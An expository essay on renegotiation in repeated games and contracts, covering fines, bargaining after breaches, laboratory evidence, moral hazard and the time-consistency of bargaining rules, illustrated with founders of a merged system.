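The one-period punishment in the prisoner's dilemma relies on the founders being unable to pay each other. It reduces their combined payoff in that period from 4 to 2. If transfers are possible, A can offer B 2 units to skip the punishment. At d = 0.9, A would get 18 instead of 17, and B would get 22 instead of 21. A merged system that distributes units to its founders makes such payments easy, so its plan should probably include fines from the start.

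Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study plans with fines. A fine makes it easier to punish one player without hurting the other, because the victim receives what the offender pays. If the players are patient and have enough to pay with in every period, strongly renegotiation-proof plans always exist, including in the price-competition games where they don't exist without payments. All of these plans come close to full efficiency. If the players are patient enough, any efficient division of the gains is possible as long as it leaves each player more than it could secure alone.

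Fines alone are not enough, because an offender could refuse to pay and cheat again, getting 3 in every period. Either founder could do this, so each would need at least 3 to keep cooperating, but together they have only 4 to share. In Baliga and Evans's plan, an offender therefore faces one period of wasteful punishment as well as a fine. Both founders then return to efficient behaviour, but the offender hands over nearly all of its gains for as long as its partner keeps to the plan. The offender complies because refusing would be slightly worse. Baliga and Evans concede that a real offender might refuse because the terms feel unfair, though they doubt that someone who broke a voluntary agreement has much ground for complaint.

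### Bargaining after a breach

These definitions leave out the talks in which founders would cancel a punishment. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) includes those talks in the game. The parties negotiate at the start of every period and can pay each other. If they fail to agree, they make no payments and follow their plan for disagreement, which may be wasteful. In equilibrium they always agree, and they split the gain over the disagreement outcome according to their bargaining power. They punish each other through the disagreement outcome, which can depend on who cheated earlier.

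In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that d is 0.9, the founders have equal bargaining power and A has just cheated. If today's talks fail, A will cooperate while B defects. Counting what the founders will agree on later, that outcome is worth 9 to A and 29 to B. Cooperating at once would give them 40 in total instead of 38, so they split the extra 2 units equally and end up with 10 and 30. To reach that split, A pays B 10 units and both cooperate again. Cheating is therefore worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, compared with 20 for staying honest.

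Cooperation now needs a discount factor of at least 1/2, up from 1/3, because bargaining with equal power always leaves an offender with an average of at least 1 unit per period. Under the one-period punishment, an offender with a discount factor of 1/3 expects an average of 0. So a plan that passes both of Farrell and Maskin's tests may still fail if the founders bargain seriously after each breach.

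In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson cite strikes and lockouts to defend the assumption that parties behave wastefully while they disagree. They argue that renegotiation-proofness amounts to assuming that the parties behave the same way whether or not they agree, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Their own solution exists for every discount factor and always gives the same combined payoff. That payoff can depend heavily on who has the bargaining power, so a change in power may affect how much founders produce as well as how they share it.

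### Proposals that nobody dares to make

A founder may also stay silent for fear of being punished for a proposal. In Safronov and Strulovici's *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, the players can respond to a rejected proposal by moving to a plan that harms the proposer and rewards the player who refused. Suppose patient founders A and B cooperate in only one period out of four, so each averages 0.5 units instead of the 2 they would get from full cooperation. If A proposes full cooperation and B refuses, A must cooperate in every period from then on, while B defects in three periods out of five. B would refuse, because B would then average 2.6 instead of 2. A would average only 0.2, so A never makes the proposal. If the same rule applies to B, both founders can remain stuck with a plan they know is poor.

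Geir Asheim had earlier described a related trap, in which agreeing to forgive is dangerous. As Farrell and Maskin explain it, a player pretends to accept the cancellation of a punishment, cheats the other, and then insists on restoring the original norm. Under that norm, both players have failed to carry out the punishment, and there is no penalty when both fail at once. Because both players know this, neither trusts an offer to forgive.

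Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, find that inefficient norms can survive even when people can challenge them arbitrarily often. How much inefficiency can last depends on how much the parties' interests conflict. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes a protocol that leads to essentially one outcome in a class of two-player games. In that outcome, each player's payoff is proportional to what that player could gain by abandoning cooperation. If a merger worked this way, the founder with the most to gain from abandoning cooperation would get the larger share, so founders might compete to increase that potential gain.

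With three or more founders, some could renegotiate without the rest, so Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit such cases. A larger group can also help enforcement, because founders who were not harmed by a breach can join in punishing it. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that renegotiation does not weaken this kind of enforcement if everyone can observe what everyone else does. Even if they cannot, renegotiation does no harm when one central party deals with many others who can talk among themselves.

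### Talking after a breach in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested whether a second conversation undermines cooperation. Pairs of students played a two-period game in which each chose a low, medium or high price. In the first period each got 60 points if both chose high, but a player who undercut with a medium price got 114 and left the other with −24. In the second period both did best by choosing high, which gave them 120 each, compared with 30 each if both chose low. Only the threat of low prices in the second period could make cheating unprofitable, and carrying it out would take as many points from the victim as from the cheater. Players who can renegotiate should therefore never cooperate in the first period.

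The students played ten rounds without communication, with a new partner each time, and by the tenth only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. Some groups could then chat before each game, and others could also chat between its two periods. The second chat weakened punishment. Among students whose partner had broken an agreement, 65 percent still chose the high price in the second period, compared with 45 percent in the groups that could chat only beforehand. After 89 percent of such breaches, at least one partner proposed high prices for the second period, and 64 percent of the pairs with such a proposal carried it out.

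Yet cooperation was higher with the second chat, and it did not decline over the rounds, even though students gained about 35 points on average by cheating in the fifth and sixth rounds with communication. Cooper and Kühn think that students kept their word to avoid a scolding. Among those whose partner cheated, 73 percent used the second chat to rebuke the cheater, often with insults.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 students with a second chat, 20 received at least one rebuke, and they broke 49 percent of their agreements. After a rebuke they broke 52 percent, so rebukes did not make them more likely to keep their word. The other 56, who were never rebuked, broke only 2 percent. They may have feared a rebuke, but some of them might have kept their word anyway.

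The explanation fits better with experiments in which players choose messages from a fixed menu and so cannot insult each other. When Cooper and Kühn let players send such messages between the periods, cooperation did not change. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that messages before a game increased cooperation, but significantly less when the players could communicate again during it. Cooper and Kühn warn that their result may not carry over to companies, whose managers may care less about a rebuke from another firm than about their colleagues' opinion.

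The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 mark when calculating founders can cooperate, but real people may need more patience to do so. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a different critical discount factor for prisoner's dilemmas in which the players can talk first, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

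## Contracts that both sides can rewrite

Founders who can rely only on threats may later agree to cancel them. A court or machine that enforces whatever they have signed solves part of this problem, because neither founder can then escape a penalty alone. But together they can still sign a new contract, and a promise never to do so has little legal force. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, cite a 1919 judgment in which Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "those who make a contract, may unmake it" and struck down a clause that forbade later changes.

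*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) illustrates the harm of renegotiation with a school test. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would rather skip the test. But pupils who expect the teacher to cancel it have little reason to study.

### Signing the second contract first

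If two parties can reach an outcome by signing a contract and later replacing it, as both expected, they can also reach it with a contract they never replace. Economists call this the renegotiation-proofness principle. The idea resembles renegotiation-proof plans in repeated games, but here an enforcer carries out the terms.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), the working-paper version of a well-known article, gives a short proof that a firm and a worker can start with the contract they would otherwise renegotiate to. Suppose they sign contract 1, and both know that the firm will later propose contract 2 and the worker will accept. If they signed contract 2 at the start instead, they would replace it only with some contract 3 that was better for the firm and no worse for the worker. But the worker would also have accepted contract 3 in place of contract 1, and the firm would have proposed it instead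 of contract 2. So no such contract 3 exists, and contract 2 would stay in place.

The proof assumes that one party makes the proposals and picks the best one available to it. If talks can end in a wasteful deal, the parties may want to amend contract 2 as well. The proof also assumes that the parties can describe the later terms in the first contract. If something happens that the contract does not cover, an amendment can make both better off. *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation* (Brennan and Watson, 2013) formalises the principle for parties who know the same facts but cannot prove them to a court.

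Dewatripont and Maskin argue that if the first contract can cover everything, the power to renegotiate can only hurt the parties, since they could have written any improvement into that contract. One can therefore find the best achievable outcome by looking only at contracts that nobody would want to amend.

### Pay after the work is done

Suppose a firm hires a worker for a project and can see whether the project succeeds but not whether the worker makes an effort. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the worker makes an effort and 0.3 otherwise. The worker's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 1 if the worker makes an effort, and another job would give a utility of 1.6. The firm is risk-neutral.

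The firm offers 9 units after success and 1 after failure. The worker's expected utility is

- with effort, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 1.6
- without effort, 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

These wages are just enough to induce effort, and they cost the firm 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 units on average.

Once the worker has made the effort, the 1 unit of utility it took can't be recovered. Until the result is known, the worker holds a gamble with an expected utility of 2.6, the same as a sure wage of 2.6², or 6.76. Replacing the gamble with that wage saves the firm 0.64 on average, which it can share with the worker. But a worker who foresees the swap will make no effort, because doing nothing gives a utility of 2.6 and working gives only 1.6.

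Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that no contract open to this kind of amendment can guarantee that the worker works. If the firm were sure the worker had worked, it would offer full insurance, and a worker who expected that would have no reason to work. In their solution, the worker works only with some probability, so the firm can't be sure the worker has worked when it offers insurance.

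The contract now lets the worker choose, after the effort, between a sure 2.56 units and the risky 9 or 1. A worker who made no effort finds the two equally good. If the firm thinks the worker made the effort with probability 0.9, it can propose a new choice between a sure 4 units and a milder gamble that pays 8.07 after success and 2.69 after failure. A worker who made the effort is as well off as before and now costs the firm 6.99 on average instead of 7.4. A worker who didn't takes the 4. The firm's average wage bill falls from 6.92 to 6.69, so it makes the proposal. If the probability of effort is 0.7, the same proposal raises the bill from 5.95 to 6.09.

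The firm has to overpay a worker who did nothing to insure one who worked, and it gains from some such proposal whenever the probability of effort is above 5/7. The probability of effort therefore cannot exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent. If success is worth 20 units to the firm and failure is worth nothing, the firm makes 8.6 on average under a contract that nobody can amend and 7.1 under this one. The worker gets 1.6 in both cases.

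The firm could get the same result by signing the plain 9-or-1 contract and offering a sure 2.56 once the time for effort has passed. Only a worker who made no effort would accept. This is an example of the renegotiation-proofness principle, since the contract with a choice includes the later offer from the start.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that workers don't have to choose at random whether to work. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the firm can't see the difference, those who mind it least will work and the others won't.

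Higher pay can make effort more likely. With wages of 16 and 4, or a sure 6.76, every outcome is worth 1 more to the worker, and the limit rises from 71 to about 80 percent. Overpaying a worker who is already well paid costs the firm more, so it has less reason to offer insurance. But a worker who makes the effort now costs 13.6 on average, so the higher wages are worthwhile for the firm only if success is extremely valuable.

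Fudenberg and Tirole described a casual impression that executive pay roughly fitted their theory. Many managers could choose between a safe bonus and stock options, and in 1980 stock-option plans were common among the largest American corporations while plans that restricted the sale of stock were rare. Companies may have had other reasons for offering the choice.

The limit on effort also depends on who proposes the amendment. According to Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) found that the original contract can survive when the worker makes the offer. This is probably because a firm may suspect that a worker who asks for safe pay did nothing. But Ma's model has several equilibria, so letting the worker propose does not guarantee effort.

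### Information that comes out too early

Parties may also rewrite a contract because they have learned something by carrying it out. Dewatripont (1989) studied this in labour contracts where only the firm knows how profitable it is. Dewatripont and Maskin explain it in their survey using the example of a firm that insures itself against bad times.

The insurer can see how many people the firm employs but not how profitable it is. To stop a firm in good times from claiming, the contract pays only if the firm cuts employment further than bad times alone would justify. A profitable firm would lose too much by making such a cut. But if the contract covers two periods, the first cut reveals that times are bad, and both sides then gain by restoring employment in the second period. A profitable firm that foresees this would have to keep the damaging cut for only one period, so a false claim becomes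 more attractive.

The parties can prevent this by requiring the same employment in the first period whether times are good or bad, so that the insurer learns nothing, or by giving up the cut in the second period. Mixing the two is often best, with a profitable firm sometimes behaving as if times were bad. Renegotiation thus tends to delay when private information comes out.

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, study a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. Suppose the seller rents out a machine for two periods at no cost. The buyer values it at either 10 or 4 units per period, with equal probability, and knows which. The discount factor is 0.9. A seller who could stick to a price of 10 in both periods would rent only to a high-value buyer and expect half of 10 + 9, or 9.5 units.

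But a buyer who refuses to pay 10 in the first period appears to have a low value, and both sides would then gain from a rent of 4 in the second. A high-value buyer can wait for that deal and gain 6 in the second period, which is worth 5.4 today. The seller can therefore charge such a buyer at most 19 − 5.4 = 13.6 for both periods. Counting the later rent from a low-value buyer, the seller expects 6.8 + 1.8 = 8.6.

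Hart and Tirole found that the best long-term contract open to renegotiation leads to an outcome closely resembling that of a durable-goods seller who cannot promise to keep the price up. Liang, in lecture notes on the article, writes that the seller earns less under such a contract than with full commitment, but more than with a series of short-term rentals. Over a long relationship, short-term rentals make a buyer reluctant to reveal that they value the good highly, because the seller can use that information to raise every later rent.

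Renegotiation raises the two sides' combined expected gains here from 9.5 to 11.3. The seller loses 0.9 units, but a low-value buyer now gets the machine for one period. Because the buyer already knows the machine's value when they sign, a seller who could rule out renegotiation would keep the rent high, even though this prevents a useful deal. Founders who sign before they learn such facts have more reason to want a contract they cannot reopen.

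### What an enforcer cannot check

Sometimes both parties know what happened but cannot prove it. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, ask what a contract can achieve in that case if the parties will renegotiate any wasteful result. They assume that the parties can predict the outcome of renegotiation, that it leaves no gains unused, and that it makes neither party worse off than under the original terms.

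Suppose a seller can spend 6 units to raise a good's value to the buyer from 10 to 20. The contract sets a price just below 20 and lets the buyer refuse delivery, which is meant to ensure that the buyer pays only for an improved good. But the buyer can also refuse an improved good and then negotiate a lower price. If the buyer and seller split the value equally, the seller gets 10 with the investment and 5 without it. The investment brings in an extra 5 but costs 6, so the seller doesn't make it.

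A more elaborate contract does no better. It could require both parties to report what happened, but if the seller reports an investment and the buyer denies it, the court can't tell who is lying, so it has to give the same order in either case. If it orders a sale at a fixed price, the seller gets the same amount with or without the investment. If it orders no sale, they trade anyway and split the value, and the investment brings the seller only 5 more. A lottery between the two orders brings less than 5. Maskin and Moore conclude that the seller can never recover more than half of the benefit it creates for the buyer.

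This limit depends largely on the assumption that neither party minds risk. If both dislike risk, the contract can punish conflicting reports with an immediate random payment. The parties have no time to renegotiate before the draw, and afterward the winner won't give the money back. Each possible result is efficient, but the risk they face before the draw hurts both, so the threat deters lying.

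The founders could also set rules for later renegotiation. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information*, show that efficient investment and good risk-sharing are typically possible if the first contract can control how renegotiation proceeds. Maskin and Moore reply that this does not cover parties who abandon the contract, since they also abandon its rules for renegotiating. A merged system that accepts amendments only through its own procedure would help if the founders can't replace that procedure.

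### Paying a third party to say no

Since courts won't enforce a ban on amendments, the firm and the worker might promise to pay an outsider 100 units if they ever change the wages. But Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the firm and the worker can bribe the outsider to allow the change. The swap saves 0.64 units, and the outsider gets nothing by blocking it, so all three gain if the outsider waives the penalty for 0.2 units. A penalty of 1,000 would work no better, and an outsider with a veto would have the same reason to sell it.

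Giving the outsider a stake in the original terms doesn't help if the stake is just a payment from the parties. Suppose the parties promise the outsider 5 units for leaving the wages alone. They can then offer 5.2 for permission to change them, which is only 0.2 more than they would have paid anyway. The outsider has to lose something the parties can't replace so cheaply. If a trustee would lose future business worth 1 unit by selling the veto, any bribe large enough to be accepted would leave the parties with no gain. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore expect a market for third parties known for their integrity. But a reputation worth 1 unit offers no protection if the deal stays secret, or if rewriting saves 10 units.

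An amendment fee has the same weakness. A fee of 1 unit would stop the swap, but a registrar who collects it would rather accept 0.3 than see no amendment. Delay is harder to negotiate away because nobody collects it. If an amendment takes effect only after the project's result is known, it comes too late to insure the worker. Rubinstein and Wolinsky find in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* that many more contracts become possible when renegotiation takes time. However, the delay works only if nobody can sell a way around it, and it also holds up useful changes. Attar and colleagues describe this trade-off in smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. A compulsory wait before an upgrade gives users time to leave, but it slows urgent repairs.

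The parties can also give up the resources they would need to rewrite the contract. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who unknowingly funds a bad project, which needs 1 unit in each of two periods and returns nothing after the first and 1.5 units after the second. The lender would never have knowingly started it, but once the first unit is spent, lending the second is profitable. Borrowers who foresee this will propose bad projects. A lender with no money left can't continue the project, and a new lender knows less about it and may refuse to fund it. However, scarce funding also discourages good projects that are slow to pay off.

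### Secrets and a private coin toss

Dewatripont and Maskin show that parties sometimes gain by choosing not to monitor each other. If the insurer can't see employment in the first period, the firm can adjust it without revealing how business is going, so the insurer has less information to use when proposing a new deal. But if a third party keeps the information secret, someone can pay that party to reveal it.

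Attar and colleagues (2026) show that a contract using secrecy but no third party can get the worker in Fudenberg and Tirole's model to work with certainty. In the example above, their contract would normally pay 9 or 1. But if the firm proposes a change, the worker may privately report this to the contract's software, which tosses a coin and shows only the worker the result. The wages rise to 16 and 4 after tails and fall to 4 and 0 after heads. The firm learns about the report and the toss only if the original contract pays out.

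Suppose the worker has made the effort and the firm offers a sure payment of 6.76. The worker reports the offer, accepts it after heads and refuses it after tails. The firm then pays 6.76 half the time and an average of 13.6 the other half, or 10.18 overall, compared with 7.4 if it had made no offer. Even the lowest offer the worker would accept after heads, about 2.56, would bring the firm's average payment to 8.08. An offer the worker would accept after tails would cost nearly 13. All of these exceed 7.4, so the firm makes no offer and the coin is never tossed.

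The scheme works only if the new deal replaces the old contract. The firm could instead keep the contract and offer a side deal that adds 6 to a wage of 1 and takes back 2 from a wage of 9. The worker then gets a sure 7, which is better than the gamble, and the firm saves 0.4 on average. If the side deal applies only to those two wages, the worker has no reason to report it. Attar and colleagues say that a modified contract can prevent such a side deal by paying a fixed wage after failure, so that the payment doesn't show whether the worker made a report. Many smart contracts also have functions that pause them or replace their code, and a founder who controls such a function could bypass the scheme.

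### A charter for hidden contributions

Suppose founder A can assign its best researchers to the merged system's next project, and B can't tell whether A has done so. Assigning them raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. A has the same attitude to risk and the same cost of effort as the worker, while B has many other projects and doesn't mind the risk of this one. The charter gives A a bonus of 9 units if the project succeeds and 1 unit if it fails.

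Once the time for assigning researchers has passed, both founders would vote to replace the bonus with a fixed payment. If A expects that vote, it keeps its best researchers at home. A machine that enforced the charter perfectly would not help, because it would also enforce the amended version. If B proposes the amendments and the founders use no device to block them, A will contribute at most 5 times out of 7. The charter might as well offer A a choice from the start between a sure 2.56 and the risky bonus.

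The problem shrinks if A doesn't mind risk either, since a fixed payment then saves nothing. A large company or a state may care little about risk on a small project, but probably not when most of its wealth is in the merged system.

Freezing the bonus until the result is known would be safer than appointing a trustee whom both founders could pay. The charter could still allow amendments to the system's other policies. But founders who keep bargaining have many ways to compensate each other. B could leave the bonus alone and promise A a larger share of the next project if this one fails, in return for a smaller share if it succeeds. The freeze would have to cover such promises, including those made outside the merger, to stop A from shedding the risk.

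## Whether a bargaining rule gives the same answer later

One founder may want to reopen a plan that the other would refuse to amend. If A and B used the Nash solution to choose the plan and A's position has since improved, A can propose applying the same rule again. A rule that is not time-consistent gives founders a reason to make such requests, even if both have kept every promise.

### Haurie's result

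Alain Haurie identified the problem in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976). In a differential game, the parties' actions continuously change a shared state, such as the amount of pollution in a lake, and that state affects what each can get from then on. According to Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Haurie pointed out that the Nash solution is not dynamically consistent when applied directly to such a game.

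*Time-consistency* (Petrosyan, 2015) explains why the Nash solution usually picks a different outcome when it is applied again in the middle of the game. By then the parties have reached a new state, where some outcomes are no longer possible and the disagreement point, which is what each party could guarantee itself alone, has changed.

A merger that goes as planned can itself cause such a change. Suppose the founders' system runs for two periods, with the usual 100 units per period and fallbacks of 20. A unit is worth the same in either period. The Nash solution gives each founder 100 units in total, which they could take as 50 per period. But running the system in the first period trains A's engineers, so in the second period A could earn 40 units from its own projects during a dispute. A new Nash bargain would then give the 60–40 split.

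The 50–50 plan is therefore not time-consistent by the usual test, which *On a class of linear-state differential games* (Hoof, 2020) also applies. Petrosyan and Yeung use a weaker test, which requires only that no party's remaining payoff ever fall below what it would get without cooperation. The 50–50 plan passes this test because A still expects 50 units and would earn only 40 alone.

### A prize of unknown value

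Chance can also change the founders' positions. Suppose A and B can receive a prize, such as time on a scarce instrument. It is equally likely to be worth 4 units to A and 1 to B, or 1 to A and 4 to B. They can share the prize but cannot pay each other, and neither gets any of it unless they agree.

If the founders bargain before they know how much each will value the prize, the Nash solution gives it to whoever turns out to value it more. Each founder then gets 4 units half the time, or 2 on average.

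If they wait and learn that the prize is worth 4 to A, the result is different. Let p be the fraction that A receives. The product of their gains is

4p × (1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. A gets 2 units and B gets 0.5. In the opposite case A gets 0.5 and B gets 2, so a founder who expects to bargain after the values are known can expect only 1.25 units.

The early plan survives if any change requires unanimous consent. When the prize is worth 4 to A, the plan gives A all of it, so A will veto any change. But the plan is not time-consistent, because a fresh Nash bargain would split the prize. B would then get 0.5 instead of nothing, so B wants to reopen the plan. Before the values were known, however, B would have lost 0.75 units on average by agreeing to allow reopening.

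B's chances depend on what happens if the new talks fail. If the system withholds the prize until both founders sign again, B can threaten to leave A with nothing. If the system carries out the old plan unless both founders change it, the disagreement point is 4 units for A and none for B. No gains are left to share, so the Nash solution is the old plan. A charter that keeps the old plan in force during disputes therefore removes the inconsistency here, provided that B cannot stop the system.

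### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

A bargaining rule is linear if each party expects the same utility whether the parties apply it before or after they learn the facts. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a linear rule that always picks a Pareto-efficient outcome must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum of utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, such a rule gives the prize to whoever values it more, however late the founders apply it.

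Myerson's other theorem uses a weaker condition, concavity, which requires that an early agreement hurt nobody, though it may help (Rachmilevitch 2012, *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*). Myerson combined concavity with Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means that removing options the rule would not have picked doesn't change its choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet all three conditions. An egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains, measured on some fixed scale.

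The Nash solution is efficient and ignores irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. An early Nash bargain must therefore hurt someone in some cases. Suppose the system will make one of two equally likely discoveries. One is worth 60 units to founder A and nothing to founder B, and the other is worth 60 units that they can divide. If they wait, A gets either 60 or 30 units, an average of 45, and B averages 15. If they bargain beforehand, the Nash solution lets A keep the discovery that only A can use and gives B all of the other one. Each then averages 30, so B will press for early talks and A will put them off.

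The table shows what each founder can expect from the prize under three rules.

| Rule | Founders agree before they know the values | Founders agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 2 | 1.25 |
| Largest sum, with equal weights | 2 | 2 |
| Equal gains | 2 | 0.8 |

The equal-gains rule does worst after the values are known because it gives most of the prize to the founder who values it less. When the prize is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, A gets a fifth of it and B gets the rest, so each gains 0.8. An early agreement hurts nobody under this rule, but the founder with the low value still has a reason to reopen it.

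Of the three rules, only the fixed weighted sum gives the same answer before and after. Its answer also stays the same when the founders' fallbacks change, because the fallbacks aren't part of the sum. For the same reason, it can leave a founder with less than they could get alone. For example, if every prize turned out to be worth 4 to A and 1 to B, A would receive all of them. The founders must also agree in advance on how to compare units of A's and B's utility and how to break ties between plans. Even then, different beliefs or discount rates can make their joint plan inconsistent.

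### Bargaining in stages

Founders may also bargain before all their options are available. Suppose their system can at first run only two small projects, one worth 40 units to A and the other worth 10 to B. When complete, it will produce a total of 100 units, which the founders can divide in any way. Neither gets anything without an agreement.

If two founders, A and B, wait and settle everything at once, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 units. If they first agree on the small projects, A gets 40 and B gets 10. They then treat this result as the new disagreement point and split the remaining 50 units equally, so A ends up with 65 and B with 35. A therefore prefers to negotiate in stages, while B would rather wait.

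In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) studied the rules that prevent this conflict. As Rachmilevitch restates Kalai's condition, the parties must reach the same final result whether they solve the full problem at once or in two steps. In the two-step version, they first solve any smaller problem whose options all belong to the full one, then use its solution as the disagreement point for the rest.

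Proportional rules meet this condition. They increase the parties' gains in a fixed ratio until no further increase is possible. The equal-gains rule is the special case where the ratio is one to one. In the example, it gives each founder 10 units from the small projects and another 40 later, for a total of 50, which is what each would have received if they had settled everything at once.

The rule's drawback is that it wastes possible gains. In the first stage it leaves 30 of A's 40 units unused because B cannot gain as much, and A never gets them if the talks collapse before the second stage. The rule would also leave idle the discovery that only A can use. The founders could let A take what B has no use for, but Rachmilevitch shows that the amended rule no longer meets Kalai's condition. In the example it leads back to 65–35.

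Proportional rules also require the founders to compare their utilities. If they count B's gains in half-units, the equal-gains rule picks a different split, whereas the Nash solution does not depend on the scale. Proportional rules are consistent only when the disagreement point moves because of an interim agreement. If A's fallback rises from 20 to 40 for some other reason, the equal-gains rule changes a 50–50 split to 60–40, just as the Nash solution does.

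Rachmilevitch shows that when nobody knows whether more options will become available, proportional rules let both parties sign an interim deal that protects them if the talks break down and has no effect on the final bargain. Given a few mild conditions, only proportional rules always allow this. Under other rules, a founder might refuse such a deal because it would weaken their position later.

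*Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) sets a weaker condition than Kalai's. It fixes the order in which the parties take up the issues and requires only that restarting from any interim agreement lead to the same later agreements. If the parties make a long series of small Nash bargains, each starting from the last agreement, the results approach a single path that meets this condition. Several other rules lead to the same path. The path does not depend on how quickly the parties work through the issues, but it can depend on the order, so the founders may still disagree about the order.

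### Payments that anticipate the next bargain

Founders who want to keep the Nash solution can schedule payments so that the amount each founder has yet to receive always equals what the solution would give them at that point. In each period, a founder receives what the solution gives them from that period on, minus what it will give them from the next period on. Petrosyan developed this method with N. N. Danilov in the 1970s.

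In the two-period merger, the Nash solution gives each founder 100 units at the start. It will give A 60 and B 40 in the second period, once A's engineers have their training. The first payments are therefore

- 100 − 60 = 40 units for A
- 100 − 40 = 60 units for B.

Each founder still gets 100 units in total. When A asks to apply the rule again in the second period, the rule gives 60–40, the same split as the schedule. B has received in advance the 10 units it will lose when A's position improves.

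A longer merger can require payments that a founder cannot afford. Suppose the system runs for eleven periods, and A's fallback rises to 40 after the first and stays there. At the start, the Nash solution gives each founder 550 units. After one period, it gives A 600 and B 400 for the remaining ten. For both totals to come to 550, B must receive 150 units in the first period, which is all 100 units available plus 50 from A. A can pay that 50 only if it has savings or can borrow.

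In an example from Petrosyan's lecture, players also have to pay in. Four players take turns deciding whether to continue. A player who stops takes 5 units, and if nobody stops, each gets 3. The first player would stop immediately, although the four could get 12 units in total by continuing. Petrosyan divides the 12 units by the Shapley value, which is based on how much each player adds to the groups it could join. At the start, the first player is assigned 6.75 units and each of the others 1.75. Under the schedule, the other three pay the first player about 5.2 units at the first stage. Most of this comes from the second player, who gets money back at the next stage. Each player can then expect at least 5.4 units from its own turn onward, so nobody gains by stopping.

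Petrosyan and Yeung give another schedule, designed for their weaker test. It spreads each party's total gain from cooperation evenly over time and, in each period, adds any drop in the value of the party's fallback for the rest of the game. In the two-period merger, A would get 30 units and then 70, while B would get 50 each time. Each founder's remaining payoff would always exceed its fallback, but the system would have to save 20 units of its first-period output for the second.

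All these schedules depend on forecasts. If the founders do not foresee that training will strengthen A, they cannot compensate B beforehand.

### When founders cannot pay each other

Payments would solve the prize problem. The founder who received the prize would pay the other 2 units, so each would have 2 whoever received it. A new Nash bargain with payments would also divide the 4 units equally, so neither founder would want to reopen the plan. But a founder cannot always compensate the other, for instance when they disagree about a goal that no resources can replace.

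Without payments, the founders can adjust only what the system does. Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour (2020), in *Stability and negotiation of long-term agreements in cooperative difference games*, treat such an agreement as a choice of Pareto weights. Fixed weights may later leave a party worse off than it would be without cooperation. The parties can change the weights to keep everyone in, but Parilina and colleagues point out that the original agreement was then not time-consistent. They show how to calculate in advance how long an agreement with given weights would last. If no agreement can last to the end, the parties can choose the most durable one and negotiate new weights when it runs out.

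*Dynamic bargaining and time-consistency in linear-state and homogeneous linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (Marín-Solano, 2022) examines parties who renegotiate continuously. In one version, a failure to agree ends cooperation for good. The weight on each party's utility is then its bargaining power divided by its current gain from cooperation. If A and B have equal power, and cooperation gains A 20 units and B 40, the system gives A's utility twice the weight of B's. The weights change as these gains change. This version always keeps both parties above their fallbacks, but the threat to end cooperation for good is hard to believe if they can resume talks the next day.

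Marín-Solano's other version assumes that a failed round interrupts cooperation only briefly. The threat is then credible, but a party may end up with less than it would get without cooperation. In both versions the parties choose what to do now and take their future bargains as given, so their plans are consistent with what they will later do. This consistency can leave the parties worse off. Founders who know they will bargain again over the prize can count on only 1.25 units each, while a plan they could not reopen would give them 2.

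Hoof avoids the problem by requiring each party to choose one constant course of action. In a class of differential games, any bargain that benefits everyone at the start then continues to do so, and renegotiation yields the same bargain. The parties cannot adapt their actions as the state changes, which may hurt them more in games outside this class.

### Changing to another acceptable division

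Some rules permit many divisions instead of picking one. A founder may then accept the rule but later ask for a different division that it also permits. Under a strongly time-consistent rule, this change does no harm, because the payments already made plus those under the new division always add up to a division the rule would have permitted at the start.

Suppose cooperation loses the founders 10 units in the first year and gains them 40 in the second, and that they accept any division that leaves neither worse off than it would be alone. They could let A take both the loss and the gain, for a net gain of 30, or let B take both. Now suppose they start with the division that favours A and switch to the other after a year. The new division looks acceptable when they adopt it, since neither founder loses from then on. But A lost 10 units in the first year and gets none of the 40, so over the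 two years it is worse off than it would have been alone.

Wu, Tur and Ye (2025), in *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players*, find the same weakness in a model of three neighbours, such as countries or factories, that pollute a shared environment. Two suffer from the pollution and the third is indifferent to it. The environment cleans itself faster in one season than in the other. If the third neighbour acts alone, it produces as much as it can. If all three cooperate, they cut emissions and keep pollution lower than any smaller alliance would.

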